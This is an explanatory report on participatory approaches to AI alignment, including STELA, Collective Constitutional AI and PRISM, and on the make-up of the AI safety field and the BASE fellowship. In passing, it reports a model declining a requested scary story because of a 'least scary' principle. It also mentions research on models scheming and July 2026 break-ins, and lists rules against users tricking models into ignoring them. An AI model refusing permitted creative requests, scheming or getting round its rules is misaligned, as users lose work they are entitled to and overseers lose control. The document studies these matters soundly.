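In one exchange, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a doctoral scholarship. The chatbot says the user is probably eligible, then retracts this after learning that the user has worked as a software engineer for five years. Participants said the chatbot had drawn a conclusion from too little information and might put someone off higher education.

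Two of the researchers turned such comments into 38 rules, and specialists checked that the rules matched what participants had said. The team then compared these rules with the published rules for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table shows the percentage of each list that fell into each of five of the team's ten categories. Some rules counted in more than one category.

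| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 30.5 | 37.5 | 73.3 | 10.6 |
| Impartial | 0.0 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 21.3 |
| Helpful | 4.9 | 16.7 | 6.7 | 19.1 |
| Humble | 4.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 12.8 |
| Respects human rights | 11.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |

Participants emphasized impartiality far more than the developers' lists did, but they didn't want every opinion given equal weight. Under one rule, replies on political issues should include several perspectives and a clear note when one side has much stronger factual support. Several participants objected to replies that treated one culture as the norm.

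The exchanges the researchers chose also limited the topics participants were likely to raise. Only Claude's rules mention existential risk, but the focus groups were discussing offensive or unhelpful replies, so the absence of extinction from their rules is weak evidence that they don't worry about it. Bergman and colleagues did not train a model on the 38 rules, and they leave open whether community rules reduce harm more than developers' rules.

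### A constitution chosen by vote

Anthropic and the San Francisco-based Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on rules from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment, which Anthropic first announced in October 2023. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match by race because the recruitment company's tools did not allow it. They admitted only people who had read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without this filter had attracted too many junk answers.

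Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275.

The researchers then ranked the statements by a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants by how they voted and found two groups, A and B. A statement's score is the share of group A that agrees with it multiplied by the share of group B that agrees. For example, if 90 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other agree, the score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

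Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed just over 85 per cent support in each. They then merged similar statements, which left 75 principles.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this a kind of majority rule. The multiplication makes it stricter than ordinary majority rule, because either group can block a statement it dislikes.

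In the example of the 1,000 raters, suppose the software had placed the 100 people in a group of their own. The statement "Replies like this are harmless" would score 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and "The AI should avoid replies like this" would score 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Neither would enter the constitution, so the model's behaviour would depend on the rest of its training. In practice, the software might not separate such a small group. The smaller of the two groups in the experiment contained about a third of the participants.

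The vote among Americans produced less explicit protection for people outside the West than Anthropic's staff had written into the company's own constitution, which had four principles against offending people from non-Western or poorer countries. Two of the researchers' opening statements said that an AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and respect non-Western perspectives. Neither is in the final public list, and Huang and colleagues do not say why. The public list does include principles on accepting people of different races and religions and on adapting to people with disabilities. Anthropic's constitution had no specific principle on disability.

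About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public put more weight on objectivity and balance than the developers had, much as the STELA groups did. A broad sample of Americans and four historically marginalised groups, consulted in very different ways, both found something missing from the developers' rules, which is better evidence than either study provides alone. Their agreement also counts against the assumption that marginalised groups mainly want a model to take their side.

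Some of the public's principles dealt with loss of control. They included choosing replies less likely to control humans or threaten humanity, and not letting users trick a model into ignoring its rules. The researchers had suggested the point about threatening humanity, but participants added related statements of their own.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the model with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. The two did about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge. Human raters found little difference in helpfulness and slightly preferred the standard model on harmlessness, though the paper labels that last result inconsistently. The findings are dated, because both models belonged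 to the generation of Claude Instant 1.2, released in 2023.

The experiment did not measure whether each model followed its constitution. In 2025 *C3AI* noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle. Individual replies suggest that the constitutions had some effect, though not always one that voters would have wanted. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the standard model wrote one and the public's model declined, apparently because of a principle favouring the "least scary" response. Participants had voted on principles without seeing how they would affect the model's replies.

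One of the moderators' decisions is also out of date. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not report anything. An AI agent that can send messages could report illegal activity, so a developer would now have to decide whether it should.

### PRISM and the choice of raters

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied how much it matters who does the rating. They recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The British and American samples roughly matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The other participants came from 33 smaller national studies. The whole sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

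In November and December 2023, participants completed a survey and then held about six conversations with chatbots. Two could be about anything, two about something important to them, and two about a subject that divided people around them. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants scored the answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One version of Llama fell seven places among participants in Asia, while a model from the French company Mistral rose seven places among participants in Africa. All these models are now obsolete, but a developer would face the same difficulty with new ones.

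Kirk and colleagues then tested what would happen if a small panel chose a model for everybody. They repeatedly drew panels from the American sample, let each panel pick the model it rated highest on average, and calculated how other people had rated that model. All-male panels tended to choose worse models for the population than mixed panels did. Panels of 100 white people gave a better average result for the whole population than representative panels of the same size, but left non-white people worse off. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-white panel, so the problem in the worked example also occurs with real ratings.

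No model satisfied everyone. When the most popular one appeared beside three others, American participants chose it at most 45 per cent of the time. People also disagreed about whether a model should reflect their values. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 on average. They rated the importance of alignment with their own values at 54 on average, and their ratings varied widely.

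Meta and Open Philanthropy provided part of PRISM's funding. So effective altruist donors, whom critics associate with research on extinction risk, have also supported research into whose preferences a model serves.

### What participants could decide

Participants in such a project might judge answers, choose the questions, set the threshold at which objections count, or decide whether a company may release a product. The table shows how much say participants had over each of these in the three studies.

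| Study | Answers | Questions | Thresholds | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STELA | Rated and discussed sample replies | Suggested missing themes in half the sessions | No say | No say |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Voted on principles, without rating replies | Wrote statements, which researchers moderated | No say | No say |
| PRISM | Rated live replies | Chose what to discuss with the models | No say | No say |

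PRISM's participants had the most freedom to choose the questions, and the voters in Collective Constitutional AI had the most influence on an actual model. STELA's participants had the best chance to explain their views, but they did not propose rules directly or talk to the chatbot. For this reason, Bergman and colleagues say their process was not "fully participatory".

The sociologist Mona Sloane and her colleagues warned in 2020 that participation can become unpaid work or mere display. They called this "participation-washing" (Peter and Devlin, 2025, *Decentralising LLM Alignment*). A company appears inclusive while it uses cheap or free labour to label data and gives communities no real influence over the design.

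Peter and Devlin add that badly paid raters tend to give the answers they think the client wants. A company can then hire raters from many countries and still get answers that reflect its own opinions. This is a serious objection to treating a diverse pool of raters as representation. Better pay alone would not solve the problem if clients could still reject work they disliked.

STELA paid its participants $75 an hour, so the complaint about pay does not apply to it. PRISM paid £9 an hour and acknowledges that participation "remains thin" because the people whose feedback improves models don't usually share in the profits.

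The complaint about display fits Collective Constitutional AI better. Its website told participants they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". Peter and Devlin, citing Anthropic, report that the company adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models. Since about half the public's concepts had no counterpart in the existing constitution, Anthropic left out most of what was new. It may have had good reasons, because some principles were vague ("most worthwhile") and others could have made the product worse. But the participants had no right to hear or challenge those reasons.

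*Power to the People?* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and her colleagues, considers what participation could achieve. Peter and Devlin cite it for the idea that participation should rebalance power between designers and the people affected, and respect what those people know from experience. Huang and colleagues cite it to distinguish inclusion from participation. Millions of people are included in a language model because their writing is in its training data, but they have no say in what it does.

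Three of the seven people who wrote *Power to the People?* also worked on STELA, so ignorance of the criticism does not explain why the experiment fell short of the ideal. A research team inside a company can invite people to talk but may lack the authority to promise them a decision. Having an outside body run the exercise does not solve this by itself. The Data Workers' Inquiry let workers choose their own questions, and the People's Panel on AI let citizens write their own recommendations, but neither could require anyone to act.

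### Proposals for more community authority

Peter and Devlin want to decentralise alignment, so that particular communities control how a model behaves in particular uses. They criticise STELA and Collective Constitutional AI for looking for universal rules. One STELA rule, for example, says a chatbot should not pretend to know the user personally. This rule suits a chatbot that gives voting advice, but it could spoil a computer game character who is meant to be the player's old friend. Asking about one use at a time also makes it easier to work out who is affected and should therefore have a say.

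Another approach keeps disagreements instead of averaging them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes Modular Pluralism, in which a general model works with several small models, each trained to represent one community or set of values. Developers can add a community without retraining the general model. In the worked example, the system could report that most people in the group described would object, even though most other people would not. But someone must still decide which communities get a model and whose writing represents them, and the owner of the general model can ignore or disconnect the small models.

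Bao and colleagues propose that developers look for cases where people with a legitimate stake disagree, and refer any that the developers cannot resolve to an accountable body. They tested four recent models on 91 invented prompts, and only 13.7 per cent of replies fully recognised and handled the conflict or uncertainty. The trial demonstrates the method but is too small to show how often models fail in ordinary use. The proposal could give communities more authority than a survey does, but only if the accountable body includes them and can overrule the developer.

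Users might also change a model's behaviour while they are using it. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, asked 12 academic researchers to keep diaries of replies that seemed wrong and then to design better ways to respond to them. Participants suggested sliders and maps for adjusting the model, and some thought that not using it was sometimes the best response. These controls would help people who have chosen to use a chatbot, but not people assessed by someone else's model, such as loan applicants.

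Who controls benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, may matter as much as who sets the rules. A benchmark's designers decide which harms to look for and what counts as passing. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 tested only for risks the designers had defined in advance. In 166, the main or only result was a simple rate, such as the percentage of harmful replies. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and just 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinction.

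Yu and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks rarely cover known problems from neighbouring fields, including the unequal harm that AI does to vulnerable groups. Among other remedies, they suggest involving outsiders in designing benchmarks and letting people submit AI failures they find. Such submissions could reveal harms that designers missed, but the designers would still choose which to include.

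*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) goes further with Samiksha, a benchmark for health chatbots. Community members and specialists decided together what to test and how to judge the answers. Involving both makes sense in medicine, because a doctor can spot a dangerous dose and a patient can tell when advice assumes a clinic that her village doesn't have. A company could also let community members set the score that a health chatbot must reach before release.

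### Cost, disagreement and specialist knowledge

Paying participants is the cheap part of consulting every affected community, though developers can object that the whole process would cost too much. STELA's 44 participants received $6,600 in total. PRISM's 1,500 participants cost about £15,750, at £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes. At STELA's rate, paying participants from 1,000 communities would cost $1.65 million, a small sum for a leading AI company.

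But it would also take 2,000 focus groups, each with a skilled moderator, specialist advisers and researchers to interpret the discussion. Somebody would have to repeat the work as models changed. Kirk and colleagues note that the expense already tempts developers to copy preferences from websites or to simulate people with language models. That is a strong case against consulting everyone about everything, but it doesn't excuse a company from consulting welfare claimants before selling a system to assess them.

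Members of a community also disagree with each other, so a developer can't simply ask what the community wants. In the worked example, 20 of the 100 group members did not find the reply harmful. PRISM's participants often gave different ratings even when they had asked the same thing. One cluster of people who asked whether God exists contained seven religious and seven irreligious participants. STELA's groups also had some separate concerns. Latino participants wanted chatbots to avoid the term "illegal aliens", and African American participants did not want chatbots to infer race from skin colour.

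This disagreement is a reason to publish how opinion divides within each group as well as between groups. It does not justify leaving the choice to the company, whose employees presumably disagree with each other too. Huang and colleagues decided against reporting results by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly because they did not want to claim that a few participants spoke for their whole group. That caution is reasonable, but it prevents anyone from checking whether the final constitution overrode a particular minority.

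Some questions need knowledge that most people don't have, and even the STELA researchers, Bergman and colleagues, did not think community preferences should always prevail. They had specialists check the rules against human rights and legal standards. The specialists found some conflicts, and the researchers concluded that developers may sometimes have to defer to experts.

Involving organisations that already defend the people affected can combine expertise with representation. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) took this approach to software that helps officials in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare. The eight participants came from the city's staff, civil society groups and the offices of municipal ombudsmen, who handle complaints against the authorities. They helped identify hazards that the city's public register of algorithms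 did not reveal, such as wrongful refusals that claimants could not contest. No one took part as a welfare claimant, so the result supports using informed intermediaries but cannot show what claimants would have added.

Judging catastrophic risks takes more expertise. A citizens' panel cannot tell whether a model's answer would help someone grow a dangerous pathogen. But specialists can't settle the whole question either, because a stricter filter may block more dangerous requests and also refuse more biology students, and how many refusals are acceptable is partly a value judgment. Specialists could estimate both effects for several filter settings and let a panel choose among them. None of the three studies let the public decide a threshold in this way.

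## Black in AI Safety and Ethics and the make-up of the safety field

Even with public consultation, people who work on AI safety still choose the research projects, and critics say those people are too similar. Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE), which started in late 2025, tries to bring more Black researchers into the field. Its founders already worked on AI safety and have asked the field's usual donors for money. BASE is therefore a good case for studying whether newcomers can change the field's research agenda or will only work within it.

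### Who works on AI safety

No survey covers the whole AI safety field, so the best figures describe groups that overlap with it. Respondents to the 2024 survey of effective altruists chose whether to take part, and its organisers suspect that less committed members often didn't. MATS, a fellowship that trains about 120 AI safety researchers at a time, published figures on its applicants in *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* For comparison, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed the broader group of AI researchers who had published at leading venues.

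| Group | People who gave their gender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists, 2024 | 1,916 | 68.8% | 26.3% |
| MATS applicants, cohort 7 | 517 | 72.9% | 24.4% |
| MATS applicants, cohort 10 (summer 2026) | 1,373 | 66.9% | 31.3% |
| AI researchers in general | 502 | 85.3% | 10.4% |

The people trying to enter AI safety may be more evenly split by gender than AI researchers as a whole, although this compares fellowship applicants with published researchers. In summer 2026, 8.3 per cent of the men and 7.0 per cent of the women who applied to MATS met the mentors' standard, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Most of the gender imbalance therefore arises before anyone reads an application.

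The figures on race and country are more lopsided. Three quarters of the effective altruists who gave their race were white. About a third of all respondents lived in the United States and 13.5 per cent in Britain, while all low- and middle-income countries together supplied about 7 per cent. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers recruited through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, of whom 47.3 per cent were in North America and 44.1 per cent in Europe. Conferences attract people who can afford to travel, so this sample may underrepresent researchers from other regions. But AI research in general looks similar. Only one of the 540 researchers in the 2025 survey who gave their region lived in Africa. MATS also asked its applicants about race, but most groups were too small for firm conclusions.

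The field's mix of disciplines is harder to measure. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field had the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in other work, such as policy. MATS's selection formula shows how a technical programme can favour people whose training resembles that of its existing researchers. For its experimental track, an applicant's score is 50 per cent research skills, 35 per cent technical skills and 15 per cent soft skills. MATS counts the research score in full if the applicant's experience directly matches the projects on offer, but multiplies it by 0.85 if the experience is adjacent and by 0.6 if it is distant. An applicant who scores 80 on everything thus gets 80 with matching experience but 64 with distant experience. The formula is a sensible way to staff existing projects, but it disadvantages applicants who might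 have proposed different ones.

### The case from inside the field

Some people who share the field's worries also criticise this narrowness. Transformer, an AI publication whose main funder is the effective altruist organisation Coefficient Giving, argues that the field's close ties harm its work. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into groups preparing for very powerful AI since January 2024. In the San Francisco Bay Area, researchers at these groups commonly have close friends or partners at the companies whose models they examine.

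In a community like this, shared assumptions can go unexamined. Transformer cites a paper on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The paper compares research on scheming to the ape-language studies of 50 years ago, whose researchers tended to see what they hoped to see. According to the paper, most claims of scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed that superhuman AI might be near. The break-ins of July 2026 are better evidence of misbehaviour than laboratory tests designed to provoke it, but METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the break-ins, belong to the same network.

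The field also lacks expertise that exists elsewhere. Many safety researchers study mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's answers by examining its internal calculations. Language researchers at universities complain that newcomers to this work ignore academic conferences and so rediscover known methods. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at these conferences. A common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

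Insularity saves time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time newer models are out. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research team, said it was much easier to take on people he knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. A field that recruits this way can keep hiring the same kind of person without anybody intending to exclude others.

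Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published after a protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026, discusses the political harm done by the field's narrow make-up. At most a couple of hundred people came to the protest, mostly men and nearly all white, and many of their signs made sense only to insiders. Far more Americans worry about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance, but the field had feared that campaigning on these subjects would push extinction out of any new law. It had also avoided publicity because it might start a race to build superintelligence. This concern had some basis, since Bostrom's bestseller on the danger helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But the field's silence left the public debate to others, including a political fund backed by AI executives and investors that reported raising more than $75 million.

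Several of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* had already named insularity as one of the community's mistakes. A more diverse membership would only partly fix this. A Black graduate who takes the same courses, moves to Berkeley and publishes on the same forums makes the field more diverse but hardly less closed. The warnings of September 2026 reached an enormous audience because an insider resigned, not because the membership had changed. Transformer's point about outside scrutiny, however, may matter less as the field grows. By one tally of accepted conference papers, 5 of 9 safety papers in 2019 were linked to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. Such tallies exclude the reports and forum posts in which the older network publishes much of its work.

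### How BASE started, and what it raised

Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) began around October 2025. Two of its three founders, Lawrence Wagner and Abigail Yohannes, had managed research at MATS, and the third, Krystal Jackson, works on AI security and risk at the University of California, Berkeley. By mid-December more than 250 people had joined its online community, more than 400 had registered interest in a fellowship and more than 50 had offered to mentor. When BASE opened applications on 16 December, it received over 50 within a day. The final number of applicants was presumably much higher.

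In its first appeal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site that many AI safety projects use, BASE argued that a fellowship would serve the field's existing aims. It said that without one, talented Black researchers outside the usual networks would probably take jobs making AI more powerful. It also argued that a treaty to pause AI would need support from Africa and Latin America, so negotiators would need experts from those regions. BASE added that members of current safety teams have similar backgrounds, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

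The last argument rests on simple probability. Suppose five reviewers each have a 30 per cent chance of overlooking a danger. If their mistakes are independent, all five overlook it about once in 400 cases (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024). If they share one blind spot, all five overlook it in 30 per cent of cases. Real reviewers fall between these extremes, and nobody has measured how much race or nationality affects the result for AI risks. Teaching every newcomer the same course would tend to make their mistakes more alike again.

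BASE asked for $350,950 to run for six months, including $155,400 for three staff and $144,000 in stipends for 30 fellows, or $4,800 each. It said it could run a smaller programme with at least $260,000. In a later appeal for $50,000, *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research*, BASE reported that it had raised about $15,000 in the previous 12 months, including $10,000 from Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS who advises BASE.

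The first cohort went ahead anyway. Opportunity Desk advertised it as a 12-week, part-time online fellowship from April to July 2026, and BASE later reported that its technical director had trained 20 of the fellows. BASE does not explain in the later appeal how it paid for the fellows, and the money it reported would have covered the planned stipends of three people.

MATS has a much larger budget than BASE. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, each fellow receives a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and travel. One stipend roughly equals the total BASE said it had raised in a year. In its $50,000 appeal, BASE budgeted $275 in computing credits per participant.

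BASE had hundreds of interested people and almost no money, which seems at odds with a common view among AI safety leaders that the field is short of talent, not money. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which drew on a meeting in February 2026, includes a comment to that effect. Funders may have doubted that a new organisation could train people well, which would be a reasonable worry about any group a few months old. But BASE had predicted in its first appeal that large funders were unlikely to pick researchers so far from the usual network, and its fundraising so far is consistent with that.

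### What the fellows studied

BASE planned four weeks of lessons followed by eight weeks of mentored research in alignment, governance or security. The lessons came from courses the field already used, including ARENA, a set of programming exercises in technical safety research, and others on governance and security. BASE aimed for at least 60 per cent of fellows to move on to further posts or training, including at MATS. Its reading group worked through material from the International AI Safety Report, the scientific report that began at Bletchley Park.

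All of this prepares people for the field as it is. In its first appeal, BASE also promised to raise money for ethics programmes separately, so that donations through Manifund could fund work on existential risk and projects aligned with effective altruism. Donors could therefore support more Black researchers without funding research on discrimination.

BASE also wanted to change what the field studies, though more quietly. It encouraged research on situations where models fail because their data contains too few examples, which could include many of the failures Buolamwini found. It also adapted the term "gradual disempowerment", which safety researchers use for the fear that people will slowly lose influence as AI takes over work and decisions. BASE uses it for what happens to Black people when they are absent from discussions about AI, because the people who remain ask narrower questions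 and recognise fewer risks. The danger BASE describes is already under way and does not require superhuman AI.

One fellow, the Brazilian researcher Mírian Silva, went much further. *Whose Safety?*, which she wrote with Serena Oduro of Data & Society, mainly during her BASE fellowship, criticises AI safety for leaving racism out of its idea of catastrophe. So a fellow could attack the agenda of the field she was training in, though it would take a list of all the fellows' projects to show whether she was an exception. BASE's research group also covers ethics, whereas the call for a second cohort, Opportunities for Youth's *BASE Fellows Fall 2026* (2026), again offers training in safety, governance and security.

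### Programmes that start elsewhere

AI Safety South Africa took the existing agenda to Africa through a fellowship in Cape Town. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can work with each other and with people, supported the programme. According to the foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, about one in 100 applicants got in. The ten fellows spent three months on research with mentors from places such as Google DeepMind, the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

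The low acceptance rate suggests that many people the programme could reach want to do this work, though it does not show how many were qualified. The fellows did not have to go to California or London. But a foreign foundation had chosen the subject, and many of those judging their ideas worked at leading institutions in rich countries.

Other programmes let fellows start from their own concerns. The digital-society group DISC at Manchester Metropolitan University and the Centre for Digital Ethics and Policy chose fellows from Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas to work online for four months on AI policy. Each fellow pursues a personal project, on subjects including the environment, misinformation and Indigenous approaches to AI, and the group writes a joint policy report. In the United States, Data for Black Lives (D4BL) gave five fellows $50,000 each for a year to develop projects for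 Black communities. The total of $250,000 was close to the minimum BASE had sought for its whole first programme.

These fellows have more freedom than BASE's to choose their research questions because they work outside the safety field. Their work may help communities directly or influence a government, but it does not give them a place on a team that tests a leading model. A BASE fellow who goes on to MATS might join such a team and find that it has already chosen its questions. Changing the safety agenda requires both access and freedom, and no programme described here clearly offers both.

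### Skill and urgency

One objection to recruiting by background is that a field with little time should take the best people. The sense of urgency is sincere. Among 59 leaders who let the organisers of the February survey publish their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent. Half thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2033. On that view, giving a place to a weaker researcher for the sake of representation could lead to deaths.

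MATS (2026) examined its own selection and found that programmes can't reliably tell who is best, which weakens this objection. The information in applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Coding test scores strongly predicted who was admitted but had almost no connection with those ratings. Only admitted applicants were rated, so the test may still have kept out people who could not program at all, but it did not identify better researchers above that minimum.

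References are a more direct problem for outsiders. References from AI safety organisations helped applicants the most, but did little to improve predictions of mentors' ratings once MATS accounted for other information. The analysis still recommends pointing out these references to reviewers. This would favour people who already have contacts in the field and improve accuracy only slightly, if at all.

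BASE looks for able people whom the usual channels miss, without asking anyone to lower the standard, so those who favour selection by skill should welcome it. The objection is stronger against spending scarce mentors' time on beginners. Another comment in the leaders' survey was that the field should recruit experienced people who can start organisations, because "most existing AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the labs". BASE says its recruits include professionals as well as students, so it could respond by favouring professionals.

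### Joining on the funders' terms

That remark about internships also supports the opposite objection, that these programmes absorb criticism. A community-centred critic would point out that BASE told donors it would "capture this talent for the alignment ecosystem". Its courses come from the field, one of its advisers runs the field's best-known fellowship, and it measures success partly by how many fellows go on to work in the field. Fellows who want such jobs have a reason to choose topics that employers will recognise. People in the field can also cite its new members as evidence that it has changed. Black in AI, by contrast, had refused Google's money in protest.

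The objection assumes that the funders have influence over BASE, but $15,000 in a year has bought them very little. *Whose Safety?* is evidence that fellows could dissent at this level of funding. A large grant would be a harder test, because BASE would then rely on it to pay salaries. BASE could protect its independence by publishing the conditions of its grants and by letting fellows choose their topics before they meet a mentor.

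Recruits may also share the field's priorities before they arrive. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports on the 2024 survey of effective altruists, in which about 1,850 people said which causes matter most. Respondents in different parts of the world ranked causes in much the same order, although those in Britain and the rest of Europe rated AI risk somewhat higher than others. People who disagree with a movement's priorities seldom join it, so a more international membership would not necessarily bring different views. The studies of grants and publications found that identity is correlated with research topic, but they covered whole professions rather than people who had applied to work on one particular danger.

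Counting Black fellows cannot show that the research agenda has changed. Better evidence would be a record of what each fellow wanted to study on arrival, what they went on to study, and who proposed any change. If most arrive with questions about policing or health and leave with projects on interpretability, the programme is mainly steering fellows towards the field's existing priorities, with less effect on the priorities themselves.

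A programme with many more good applicants than places could choose by lottery among those it cannot rank. Two years later, it could measure the fellowship's effect on its fellows by comparing the winners' research topics with those of the applicants who lost the draw. To see the fellows' effect on the field, an outsider would have to check whether established laboratories took up the fellows' questions, whether funders paid for a second round of such work, and whether any former fellow controlled a budget.

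## A count of what safety papers study, 2020 to 2025

In November 2026, Mírian Silva, the Brazilian BASE fellow, and Serena Oduro reported in *Whose Safety?* a count of what safety researchers had published at ten leading conferences over six years. They asked whether this research deals with harm to Black people and found that almost none of it does. Their figures also show that very few of the papers deal directly with the catastrophes the field is known for.

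### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe

Silva and Oduro take their argument from the cultural theorist Sylvia Wynter. In a 2003 essay, Wynter argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the prosperous white man, as if he were all of humanity. Older societies had used religious distinctions, such as mortal and immortal, to define what it meant to be human. According to Wynter, the secular West replaced these with a distinction between human and subhuman, classed Black and Indigenous peoples as subhuman, and used that classification to justify slavery and colonial rule.

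On this view, people who define AI safety also choose whose well-being is treated as everyone's. If they class losing control of an AI system as a catastrophe and a health algorithm that overlooks Black patients as bias, they have ranked the two harms before anyone has measured them. Silva and Oduro think anti-Blackness is catastrophic by any fair standard, because it reorganised land, labour and human life across the world. They also rely on Gebru and Torres's history of the field's roots in eugenics, but the count does not depend on it.

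They find the same ranking in the kind of safety framework that AI companies promised at the Seoul summit. Most frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but set no limit for a model that systematically disadvantages Black people in housing, jobs or criminal justice. Companies can write such rules, though. Nvidia's framework sends cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

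Silva and Oduro drew three predictions from Wynter and said what would refute each.

| Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Research on racial harm stays out of the conferences where safety papers appear | Such research rises at machine learning and language conferences alongside safety |
| Safety papers rely on measurements of models | They use evidence from people, deployed systems and audits about as often as ethics papers do |
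| Researchers describe racial harm as bias, even when a safety measure causes it | They describe it in safety terms |

### How the count worked

Silva and Oduro collected the main-track papers from ten conferences, four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on AI ethics, and kept the 69,290 that had a usable abstract. Only 2.5 per cent of these came from the ethics conferences.

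A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It was instructed to put unclear cases in safety or ethics, because a later check could only remove papers, not recover them. This left 8,374 papers.

Another version of the model then read these with longer instructions. It dropped papers in which safety or ethics was only a side concern. For the rest, it recorded the topic, methods, kind of evidence, treatment of race and any mention of harm to people. Before coding race, it had to copy out the abstract's relevant phrase. The final set contained 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

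To test the labels, Silva and Oduro had a model from a different family, Gemma 4, repeat the work on samples. Two models can agree often by luck if nearly every paper gets the same label, so they also reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The models' kappa was 0.91 on whether an abstract names Black communities and 0.70 on whether it mentions harm to people. It was lowest, at 0.46, on whether the safety or ethics concern was central enough to keep the paper. On that question, the models agreed on 85 per cent of papers, but the kappa implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 72 per cent.

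One of the two researchers then judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and upheld the original label in 96 cases. This is reassuring about the disputed papers, but the check would miss any mistake that both models made. Outsiders cannot yet check the labels because Silva and Oduro plan to release their data only after a venue accepts the paper.

### What the papers contain

The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, and safety papers first outnumbered them in 2025.

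Silva and Oduro say that safety has overshadowed ethics. That may be true in politics, but safety papers did not push ethics papers out of these ten conferences, where the ethics share rose from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent. Their claim has more support at the machine learning and language conferences, where the ethics share had fallen to 4.2 per cent by 2025. A count of papers cannot show whether ethics research would have grown faster if it had not competed with safety research for students and grants.

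The next table gives the main topics of the safety papers and the percentage of abstracts on each topic that mention harm to people. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check.

| Main topic | Papers | Share of safety papers | Mention harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% | 2% |
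| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% | 22% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% | 17% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% | 7% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% | 8% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% | 5% |
| Tests for harmful or untrustworthy output | 91 | 4.2% | 26% |
| Scheming, dangerous capabilities, control and biological risk | 28 | 1.3% | not reported |
| Other topics | 118 | 5.4% | not reported |

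Harm to people is mentioned in 11.3 per cent of safety abstracts and 77.8 per cent of ethics abstracts. The model was instructed to ignore catastrophic risk and general references to "harmful content", so a paper that mentioned only human extinction would not count. The 11.3 per cent therefore measures attention to the kinds of harm that ethics researchers study. Interpretability papers also lower the figure, since a paper on a model's internal calculations may have no reason to mention harm to people. Without them, the safety share would be about 16 per cent, still far below the ethics share.

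The two fields also use different evidence. A paper can appear in several rows of this table.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
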